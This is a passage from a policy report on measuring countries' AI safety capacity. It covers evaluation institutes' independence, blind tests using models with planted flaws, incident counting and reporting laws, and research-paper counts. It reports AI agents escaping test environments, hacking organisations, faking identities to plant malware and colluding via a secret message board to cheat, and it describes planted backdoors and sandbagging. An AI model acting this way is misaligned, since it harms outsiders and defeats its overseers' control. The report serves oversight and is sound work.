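| Reports | Split one study into several posts | Reports detailed enough for another team to repeat the test |
| Vulnerabilities | Count every successful attack separately | Distinct flaws that the developer confirmed, with the hours each took to find |
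| Reused tools | Download the package automatically | Other organisations' published tests that used the tool |
| Changed decisions | Claim credit for a change already planned | Dated findings that the decision-maker names as a reason |

### The US centre from 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, it and the UK institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change by complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

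In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told the centre to study Chinese frontier models, including how closely they followed Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. That September, the centre published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it judged the most capable Chinese model it had assessed but about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

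By then the centre was losing its leaders. In April it had hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that he was pushed out after four days. Transformer writes that the White House intervened, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, became acting director and still held the post in November.

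The dispute over publication began with an executive order on 2 June 2026. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, writes that the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and another security agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, partly because its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

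The centre did not stop publishing completely, although ABC News reported in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". It released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the joint Kimi K3 results six days later, and NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. All three models are Chinese. The most recent assessment on that list devoted to an American model appears to be one of the joint tests with Britain from 2024, so the centre was publishing little about American models even before the June order.

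The reports on Chinese models also became narrower. Khanna (2026), the leading Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, complained that the centre's latest evaluations no longer included results on propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan had called for them.

In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and became more closely tied to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News, citing two former officials, adds that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

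The centre still issues guidance. In October it joined the NSA and the country's cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents slip out of control during training or testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes advice on monitoring agents, shutting them down, keeping evidence and notifying the government. On 24 November the centre published a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. The public can comment on it until 22 February 2027. These documents suggest that the centre has some technical expertise, since they would be hard to write without it.

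Some critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's work, or that officials could alter or play down its findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that moving closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official similarly justified moving the staff by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions. The episode with Mythos and Fable supports this argument, since the centre had little influence when it was further away.

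Both readings can be correct, because a body can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to publish its findings. So far there is more evidence for the loss of independence. The White House reportedly removed a director, and officials reportedly stopped reports, while the case for greater influence rests mainly on officials' hopes for the move. A clear sign of influence would be a decision that followed the centre's findings against the wishes of a powerful company.

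### What an outsider can infer from silence

Sources told Transformer in July that the centre was still testing frontier models as it always had. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and many people in Washington rate its technical staff highly. Anyone judging the centre by its recent reports on American models would have concluded that it lacked technical skill.

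An institute may publish nothing because it tested nothing, because it tested a model and found nothing, or because someone stopped it from reporting what it found. A lack of publications is weaker evidence of low skill if the institute was not free to publish. Suppose a skilled institute publishes something in 80% of quarters and an unskilled one in 30%, and an observer initially thinks an institute is equally likely to be either. After one quarter without a publication, the chance that the institute is skilled falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. If a publication ban cuts both rates to 5%, the chance stays at 50%, because skilled and unskilled institutes are then equally likely to publish nothing.

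Without revealing anything sensitive, an institute could publish how many evaluations it completed each year, how many of those it reported publicly, and who decided to withhold the rest. This would make a lack of published results easier to interpret. A parliamentary committee or a national auditor could check the totals in private.

### Indicators of independence

The American case suggests recording any institute's legal basis, how well its budget is protected, how long its leaders stay, and whether it publishes unwelcome findings.

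| Indicator | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No law set out its duties as of July 2026 | Part of a ministry, with no power to demand models |
| Protected budget | Congress decides every year | Four-year allocation |
| Leadership | Directors for four days and about three months in 2026, then an acting one | Interim director from September 2025, a new director a year later |
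| Unwelcome findings | Model assessments since June 2026 concern only Chinese models | Critical results on OpenAI's models and on its own safety failure |

A legal basis makes it harder for a new administration to abolish an institute or quietly change its job. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's present duties into law. But an institute with a legal duty to test may still lack the right to publish. In 1986, after army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about an armoured vehicle, Congress made the Pentagon's testing office responsible for trials with live ammunition. The Pentagon has nonetheless ended the office's public reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Graders should therefore check whether the law requires publication and whether any official can override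 that requirement.

One measure of leadership is the share of the past two years in which an institute had a permanent head. Between Burns's removal in late April and 8 November, the US centre had a permanent head for less than half the time, or for none of it if Fall's appointment was always temporary. A long tenure is only mild evidence of independence, since a director may last for years by never upsetting anyone. A government dismissing a director without giving a professional reason is stronger evidence that the institute lacks independence.

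Published findings are better evidence of an evaluator's candour when they embarrass the evaluator or its own government. American reports on the flaws of Chinese models may be excellent, but they carry no political risk for the US government. In September 2026 the UK institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In August, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute disclosed that AI agents had got out of control in its own cyber tests. The August disclosure is better evidence of candour because the institute was reporting its own failure rather than criticising a foreign company. A damaging report on an AI system that the British government had just bought would be stronger evidence still.

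Parliament's access to an institute is another simple indicator. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the UK institute in July 2026, but the request "went unconfirmed" until September, according to the chair's letter (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). One slow reply may just be poor administration in a busy summer, but repeated delays would suggest that the institute or its ministry was avoiding questions.

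### How laboratories prove their competence

None of these indicators measures evaluators' skill. An independent institute with an excellent publication record could miss most of the flaws in the models it tests without anyone noticing, because the total number of flaws is unknown.

Laboratories that measure things like lead in drinking water solved this problem long ago with proficiency tests. An organiser prepares a batch of water, divides it into identical bottles and sends one to each laboratory without revealing how much lead it contains. The laboratories work separately and return their results by a deadline. The organiser then gives each a score:

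z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ allowed spread

If the water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the allowed spread is 1, a laboratory that reports 10.8 gets a z-score of 0.8, and one that reports 13.5 gets 3.5. By the usual convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a laboratory that scores above 3 or below −3 has to find out what went wrong.

AI safety institutes have run joint testing exercises through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One exercise, which the UK institute described in July 2025, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. The network has since worked on lists of good practice and open questions, most recently at its Seoul meeting in July 2026.

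In joint exercises, as in proficiency tests, several institutes work on the same problem. This can reveal, for instance, that two teams got different results because one gave the model better tools. But the 2025 exercise aimed to improve methods, which is easier when teams talk to each other and know what they are testing. A proficiency test requires teams to work separately on a problem whose answer the organiser has hidden.

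The Kimi K3 assessment was also a collaboration, and it produced one pooled result. If the British and American testers had run the same tests separately and sealed their results before comparing them, outsiders would have learned how closely two of the world's leading testing bodies agree. Even close agreement would not prove them right, because a model that cheats on a test might fool both teams in the same way, and there is no reference value for a real model's dangerous abilities.

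### A blind test with planted flaws

An organiser can create a reference value by planting flaws in models. Researchers have trained models with hidden aims and asked teams to find those aims, and an organiser could use the same method to compare institutes. Suppose a university prepares 12 models, eight with one planted flaw each and four with none. One flawed model might drop its safeguards when it sees a certain phrase, another might hide its skill at cyberattacks, and a third might copy private files to an outside address when it works as an agent. Each institute gets the same access to the models and may use five evaluators for three weeks. It then submits a verdict on every model, with evidence, to judges who do not know which institute wrote it.

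The test includes clean models to detect guessing. The score should subtract false alarms, because otherwise a team could get full marks by declaring every model flawed. Two hypothetical teams might score as follows.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws correctly described | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Clean models wrongly accused | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | 87.5% − 75% = 12.5 points | 75% − 0% = 75 points |

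Team A found more flaws, but a minister could hardly act on its warnings, because it accuses most clean models too.

Eight flaws are too few to rank institutes precisely. If one team finds 75% of such flaws in the long run and another finds 50%, the better team will come out ahead in about 79% of tests with eight flaws. The two will tie in 12%, and the weaker team will win in 9%. With 24 flaws, the better team would win roughly 95% of the time. The organiser could reach 24 by running the test three years in a row and adding up the results. Until then, it would be fairer to put institutes into a few broad bands.

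The cost is moderate. At $350,000 a year per specialist, the American estimate used earlier, five people for three weeks would cost each institute about $101,000. Ten institutes would spend about $1 million in total, and employing six people for half a year to prepare the models would add about the same amount, excluding computing costs. The lost time may be a more serious objection, because a small institute would have to take five evaluators away from evaluating real models for three weeks.

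The biggest weakness of this design is that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Deliberately training a flaw into a model can leave traces that make it easier to find than one that arises by accident. A planted flaw can also be harder to find than a natural one, if the organisers hide it well. The test also rewards evaluators for finding the kinds of flaws the organisers thought of, while the worst danger in a new model might be one that nobody has imagined.

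The flaws would also have to be kept secret. A leaked list would ruin the comparison, and the organisers could not reuse old flaws because institutes would train their staff on them. Models with dangerous abilities would need secure storage. The organisers would probably have to start from open-weight models, which are some months behind the most capable models.

Evaluators may also try harder when they know they are being graded. Some forensic laboratories avoid this by hiding dummy cases among their analysts' ordinary work. An AI developer could similarly submit a version of a model with a planted flaw, if its access agreement with the institute allowed this and a senior official knew. This would show how the institute normally performs, but it would also take up some of the few days testers have before a release.

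### Which measures of output to trust

A blind test measures evaluators' skill better than any count of publications, at least for the kinds of flaws it includes. Flaws that a developer confirmed and fixed are the best existing measure, especially if the institute reports the hours it spent. The independence indicators do not measure skill, but they are needed to judge whether a short list of publications is a bad sign.

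The numbers of models tested and reports published are the easiest indicators to inflate. The number of confirmed flaws is harder to inflate because a developer has little reason to admit to a weakness that does not exist, though a friendly developer might help an institute by listing trivial flaws. A record of findings that embarrassed the government is harder to fake than a law guaranteeing independence, which the government can pass and then ignore.

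The main obstacle is comparing countries. Britain and the United States publish enough for a rough comparison, but most countries do not, and no government has an obvious reason to join a test in which it might publicly do badly. Schemes that test laboratories' skill often deal with this by giving each participant a code number, so that everyone sees all the scores but each laboratory can identify only its own. AI institutes could start this way. Outsiders could not rank countries from the coded results, but a government whose testers did well could reveal its number.

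## Incident reporting and the problem of reading a high count

Even good evaluators miss flaws, and some dangerous behaviour appears only after millions of people use a model or a company connects it to real systems. The simplest way to track such failures is to count the AI incidents recorded in each country each year. This count depends on how hard people look for incidents as well as on how much goes wrong, so a high number is often not bad news.

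### From event to statistic

Before an incident can appear in a statistic, somebody has to notice it and report it. Somebody else then has to recognise that AI played a part, find out what happened and publish the result. The following example of two invented countries shows how many cases can be lost at these steps.

| | Eastland | Westland |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents that somebody notices | 80 | 60 |
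| Incidents that somebody reports | 60 | 20 |
| Reports correctly classified as AI incidents | 54 | 15 |
| Incidents investigated | 27 | 3 |
| Investigations with published lessons | 18 | 1 |

Suppose Eastland has 100 incidents and people report 60% of them, while Westland has 200 and people report 10%. Eastland would have a count of 60 and Westland a count of 20, even though Eastland is safer. If Westland's reporting rate rose to 60%, its count would rise to 120 without any additional harm.

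An AI failure can be much harder to notice than a train crash. In spring 2026, a group of OpenAI's models that were supposed to answer cybersecurity test questions began colluding to cheat and swapped notes on a secret message board. Staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), even though OpenAI ran the models and had a far better view of them than any outsider.

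People who do notice a failure may have good reasons to keep quiet. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) points out that a company's honest account of a harm, like an outside evaluator's records, can become evidence in a lawsuit against it. Company lawyers have reason to worry, because in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly two thousand similar suits were pending. The companies that best understand AI failures therefore have a strong incentive not to write them down. Employees could report failures themselves, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments to the state's AI safety law narrowed its protection for whistleblowers.

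Incident counts also miss cases that are recorded as something else. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account, the police may record it simply as fraud. As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Even with a definition, database editors often cannot be sure what caused an event, how much harm it did or which system was involved. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats this uncertainty as unavoidable.

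People learn from an incident report only if someone investigates the incident and publishes the findings. Eastland's 60 reports would do little to help its evaluators if a ministry kept them in its files without explaining what went wrong.

### Two databases built from the news

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automatic service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated events. Another model reads up to three articles from different outlets to fill in details such as the country and type of harm. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a story that returns to the news a week later may well become a second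 entry.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers a very wide range of events. Of its 17 entries dated 1 December 2026, six were hazards, including a warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. In April the monitor had labelled a South Korean brokerage's fraud-detection system an "AI incident" because it had prevented losses. In July it accepted an "unverified and anonymous" claim that an AI model had replaced most of a software team.

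One of the December entries lists a test as a British incident. In the test, OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The same entry also covers a real breach of Canadian government networks, which has a separate entry. Counting tests as incidents makes safety capacity harder to measure, because a country can add to its count by testing dangerous models, as a capable country should.

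People make more of the decisions at the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that McGregor founded. Anyone can submit a report, and editors combine reports of the same event under one number. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, up from an earlier count of 108 for the three months to January. The database's numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November. Since spring the database has grown by about 55 incidents a month and the OECD's monitor by almost 700 entries.

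The database is unsuitable for comparing countries, even with careful human editing. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had come across reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through older local coverage to find incidents that the foreign press had missed. This preserved cases that would otherwise be hard to find, but it also means that Kosovo's high count is the result of one editor's curiosity. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

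### Reading the rise from 366 to 7,979

The *Global Index for AI Safety* quotes the OECD monitor's figures as evidence that the world is becoming more dangerous. They show 366 incidents in 2022, 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024, although the last figure covers only the months to October. That is almost a 22-fold rise. Several things could have contributed to it:

count = harmful events × share that reaches the news × share the software recognises × entries per event

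If harmful events tripled and each became seven times as likely to reach the news, the count would rise 21-fold.

Some of the rise surely reflects more news coverage, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a daily news subject. According to the monitor's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the rest of AI coverage grew even faster. The falling share does not show that AI became safer per use, because AI news also includes stories about share prices and product launches.

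Incident reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to TIME. They therefore reached 2.25 times their 2022 number in two years, compared with almost 22 times for the OECD. TIME attributes part of even this smaller rise to greater media attention. But the smaller figure could also be too low, because volunteers and editors can process only so many cases. The true increase in harm may well lie between the two, but neither source shows where. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-enabled scams, blackmail and similar abuses as well documented, but finds that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

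Changes in method make the trend even harder to read.

| Date | Entries in the OECD's monitor |
|---|---|
| October 2024 (sum of the yearly figures in the ranking) | 13,469 |
| 25 April 2026 | about 14,557 |
| 14 September 2026 | about 17,629 |
| 16 September 2026 | about 17,048 |
| 1 December 2026 | about 19,533 |

In the 18 months to April 2026, the OECD's total rose by only 1,088. Its description of its method gives a rate of around ten new incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Even ten a day would have added about 5,400. The most likely explanation is that thousands of older entries disappeared. The OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries with the new one, so the widely cited figure of 7,979 may no longer match its records. The total can also fall abruptly, as it did between the OECD pages for 14 and 16 September.

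The data are better suited to tracking what journalists write about. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and follows each theme's share of coverage. By December the monitor's page had begun to call it a "media discourse monitor".

### Why a penalty for incidents rewards silence

The ranking that includes these figures also lowers a country's score when the monitor records more incidents there. Under such a rule, Westland would outscore Eastland. A government considering a new reporting law would know that its score would fall as soon as people began to comply. It could raise its score by closing its incident register or obstructing investigative journalists, though neither would protect anyone from AI.

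The number of recorded AI incidents should neither raise nor lower a country's score for safety capacity. The count depends partly on how much AI people in the country use and how many AI companies are based there. If recorded incidents earned points, a ministry could also raise the score by logging trivial errors, such as a chatbot's wrong answers about train times. The individual cases are still worth reading.

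### What companies must report by law

Legal duties could produce better data, since they reach companies whose failures never make the news. McGregor notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only in the most serious cases, and that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and share the data at scale. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier-AI laws that address incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The table compares the EU's duty with the California and New York laws, as originally enacted or first amended.

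| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
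| What becomes public | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Yearly reports from a new state office |

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines, though the deadlines look strict. California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights. The second is death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most near misses fall outside these categories. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, since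 it includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but it also centres on harm that has already occurred.

The United States is further behind at the federal level. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found no concerted federal effort to monitor and compile AI incidents, and proposed a mix of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. Raunak and Cihon (2026), of NIST and its AI centre, were still "sketching the problem space" in their presentation *AI Incident Management*. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define the main terms and begin with voluntary reporting.

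Companies might also benefit from such a system. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

### Who learned about the escapes of 2026

In summer 2026, developers and the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had, during tests, left the environments meant to contain them. These cases strained reporting arrangements because several involved damage to outsiders but apparently no injuries.

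Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to announce their own incidents. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had left a test and hacked three organisations on their own. OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier. The companies may have told some authorities privately before then, but the public learned only what the companies had noticed and decided to reveal.

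California had a reporting law, SB 53, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but the law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks that was a mistake. The governor had vetoed his earlier bill and signed the narrower SB 53. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A score based only on whether a reporting law exists would not reflect this gap in coverage.

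The UK institute learned of some cases first-hand because they happened in its own tests, so the British government did not need a developer to agree to share the information. In early August, the institute and OpenAI disclosed further escapes on the same day (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website. The agents in the British tests ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

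YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported in late September that Australia was conducting a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent reached non-public files and wrote files to one of its internal government servers. A government with weaker computer forensics might never discover such a breach, and its incident count would stay at zero.

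Epoch AI, a small research organisation, published one of the quickest public accounts of an incident. In late October, agents operated by Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety tests, tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website and impersonated members of its staff. There were three events, the first of which took place without Epoch's approval or any warning. By mid-November, Epoch had published its report and the AI Incident Database had logged the case. But Epoch did not name the models involved, which evaluators would want to know, because it had not independently verified which ones they were.

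In a future case, three dates would reveal a lot about a country's reporting system: when someone noticed the escape, when a public authority learned of it, and when other developers could read about the cause.

### Evidence from aviation and hospitals

McGregor credits much of aviation's safety record to the systematic study of past failures. This is hard to prove, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, but one accident shows what can happen when a warning doesn't reach other airlines. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

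Two years later, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and which removes names from the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often problems occur, for the same reason that Atherton does.

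Hospitals provide better evidence on whether more reporting goes with safer practice. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) studied eight hospital units and found higher recorded rates of medication errors in those with better leadership and working relationships. Staff in these units seemed more willing to talk about mistakes, so more of them were recorded. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) found that staff in English hospitals with higher reporting rates also described a better safety culture.

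However, Hutchinson and colleagues found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed nearly six million reports from England. Hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims per bed, but again there was no significant link with mortality. Death rates are a crude test because they depend heavily on how ill the patients were to begin with. Still, the evidence linking reporting to openness is much stronger than the evidence that reporting saves lives.

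The number of reports can also be high when the reporting rate is very low. In *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007), reviewers read the notes of about 1,000 admissions to one English hospital and found 303 incidents. The hospital's reporting system contained only 33 of these, or 11%, and about 5% of the cases in which a patient was harmed.

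### Measuring the reporting system

The same method could estimate the reporting rate for AI. Auditors would take a random sample of the records in which incidents leave traces, such as AI agents' activity logs and customer complaints, and check how many of the incidents they found were already in the official register. The estimated total is then

incidents = incidents in the register ÷ share of audited incidents that the register contains

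Suppose auditors find 60 incidents in each of the two invented countries. Eastland's register contains 36 of them and Westland's contains six.

| | Eastland | Westland |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the register | 60 | 20 |
| Estimated reporting rate | 60% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Range, allowing for chance in the sample | 84 to 127 | 99 to 429 |

The ranges overlap slightly, but the audit corrects the false impression that Westland is safer. It would still miss incidents that leave no trace in any record, and it would overestimate the reporting rate if the incidents auditors find most easily are also the ones people report most often.

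A full audit would be a big undertaking, and simpler measures can show whether reports lead anywhere.

| Measure | What to record | How a country could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Who must report what, to whom, how soon and with what penalty | Pass a law so narrow that almost nothing qualifies |
| Protected near-miss reports | Number received, and protection from punishment and lawsuits | Encourage trivial reports |
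| Delay | Median days from event to notice, notice to report, and report to publication | Start the clock late |
| Share investigated | Reports with an established cause, divided by all reports | Reject difficult reports, or call a brief check an investigation |
| Lessons published | Findings detailed enough for another developer to act on | Split one lesson into several notices |

Near misses deserve particular attention because they can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. An agent that tries to leave a test environment and fails may expose the same flaw as one that succeeds. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, since computer security already has ways of sharing information about vulnerabilities. This would be politically easier than collecting evidence of harm that companies could be sued over. However, a security register would probably leave out many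 other failures, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

Analysts should report all three parts of the delay because each has a different remedy. The weeks in which OpenAI failed to notice the incident call for better monitoring, whereas a report that waits six months for an official to act calls for more staff or a deadline. An average could hide a few very slow reports, so analysts should give the longest delay alongside the median. They should also include open cases, or a ministry could improve its figures by never finishing the difficult ones.

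### Incident measures and the three tests

Raw incident counts are a poor indicator of capacity because a rise can have many different causes. The audited reporting rate and the share of reports investigated are much better indicators, because both rise when people get better at finding and explaining failures. Neither measures whether developers then fix the problem, so published lessons should record any repair that followed.

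The audited rate is also the hardest of these measures to fake, provided the auditors choose the sample and have full access to the records. A legal duty is the easiest, since a parliament can pass an impressive law that uncovers no incidents. Protected near-miss reports are in between, because their number is easy to pad, but anyone who reads a random sample will notice if most are trivial.

The OECD's monitor is generally easier to compare across countries than registers created by law, because it covers the whole world, but it measures news coverage. The legal registers cover only the EU and a few American states, use different definitions, and make little data public. California's first yearly summary is due in 2027. If it lists no incidents from the summer of 2026, that will be better evidence of a narrow legal definition than of safe AI in California.

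## Counting alignment and safety publications

Much of the work on remedies for AI failures appears first in research papers, and the simplest way to compare countries' research is to count papers. Two of the main counts differ on which country leads. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University in Washington, credits the United States with 21% of AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and China with 12%. The Beijing-led *Global Index for AI Safety* puts China slightly ahead, with 28.8% to 28.1%. The two teams made different choices at nearly every step in turning a set of papers into national totals.

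### From a pile of papers to a national total

The first choice is the database. ETO built its own from five sources, and it holds more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO's *Documentation* states that the database lacks many Chinese journals, because ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to them. ETO therefore counts only articles with an English title or abstract. The Beijing team used DBLP, a computer science bibliography.

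ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or malicious), explainability, unwanted bias, and alignment, which means getting a system to follow human values and intentions. A study of whether a car's camera can recognise road signs in fog would count. The definition leaves out most work on privacy, and policy papers, such as a proposal for how governments should test frontier models, probably wouldn't qualify.

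ETO trained software to identify safety research among millions of abstracts. Staff marked 2,806 articles by hand as safety research or not. Colleagues independently marked 256 of the same articles and agreed with them only 75% of the time. In tests, about 73% of the articles the software labelled as safety research were correctly labelled, and it found about 80% of the actual safety articles. The wrongly included and missed articles nearly cancel out in a total. If the software labelled 1,000 articles as safety research, 731 would be correct, and the true total would be about 916 (731 ÷ 0.798).

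However, the errors may not cancel out for each country. If the software is right about 80% of the papers it labels as safety research for one country and 60% for another, counts of 1,000 each would include 800 and 600 real safety papers. The software may also make more mistakes on the full database than it did in the tests, because safety papers are rare in the database, while the candidates for hand-marking included papers from safety-related conferences.

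ETO assigns papers to countries by the employers that authors list, so a paper by a Brazilian working in Toronto counts for Canada. But 28% of the organisations in the database have no recorded country. Software that merges different versions of an organisation's name may also turn "Google UK" into "Google", and work done in London would then count as American.

The last step is to decide how to share credit among countries. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives the example of a paper with four authors at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French one.

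| Counting rule | United States | China | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

ETO's *Documentation* of its Research Almanac, the website that presents these figures, specifies whole counting. Whole counting shows how many papers a country contributed to, while fractional counting is better for estimating how much of the work it did. If a country supplies one of the five authors on each of 100 papers, it gets 100 papers under whole counting and 20 under fractional counting. Small countries with many foreign partners therefore tend to look better under whole counting.

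### Where the two counts really disagree

The published percentages are misleading because the teams divided by different totals. ETO divided by all safety articles, including those with no known country. The Beijing team divided by the total for its 40 countries. For both teams, the last two rows below use the papers of the ten countries that lead ETO's list as the denominator.

| | ETO | *Global Index for AI Safety* |
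|---|---|---|
| American papers | 11,829 | 9,319 |
| Chinese papers | 6,772 | 9,521 |
| Published shares, US and China | 21% and 12% | 28.1% and 28.8% |
| American share of the ten countries' papers | 37% | 34% |
| Chinese share of the ten countries' papers | 21% | 34% |

On this basis, the teams roughly agree about the United States and disagree mainly about China. The Beijing team found about 2,700 more Chinese papers than ETO did, although it found fewer papers from eight of the other nine countries. For India, it found 784 papers and ETO found 2,327.

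The two counts probably differ partly because ETO mostly leaves out privacy research, which is one of the main topics in the Beijing count. The Beijing team also selected papers differently, using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model, and keywords based on the first International AI Safety Report. The published figures don't show how much each factor matters.

Each team's own country comes first in its count. This is a good reason to let outsiders repeat the work, though it doesn't prove that either team is biased. ETO's *Documentation* of a companion dataset describes safety labels for use with OpenAlex, an open database of research. Anyone could use them to recount the papers by country, under either counting rule.

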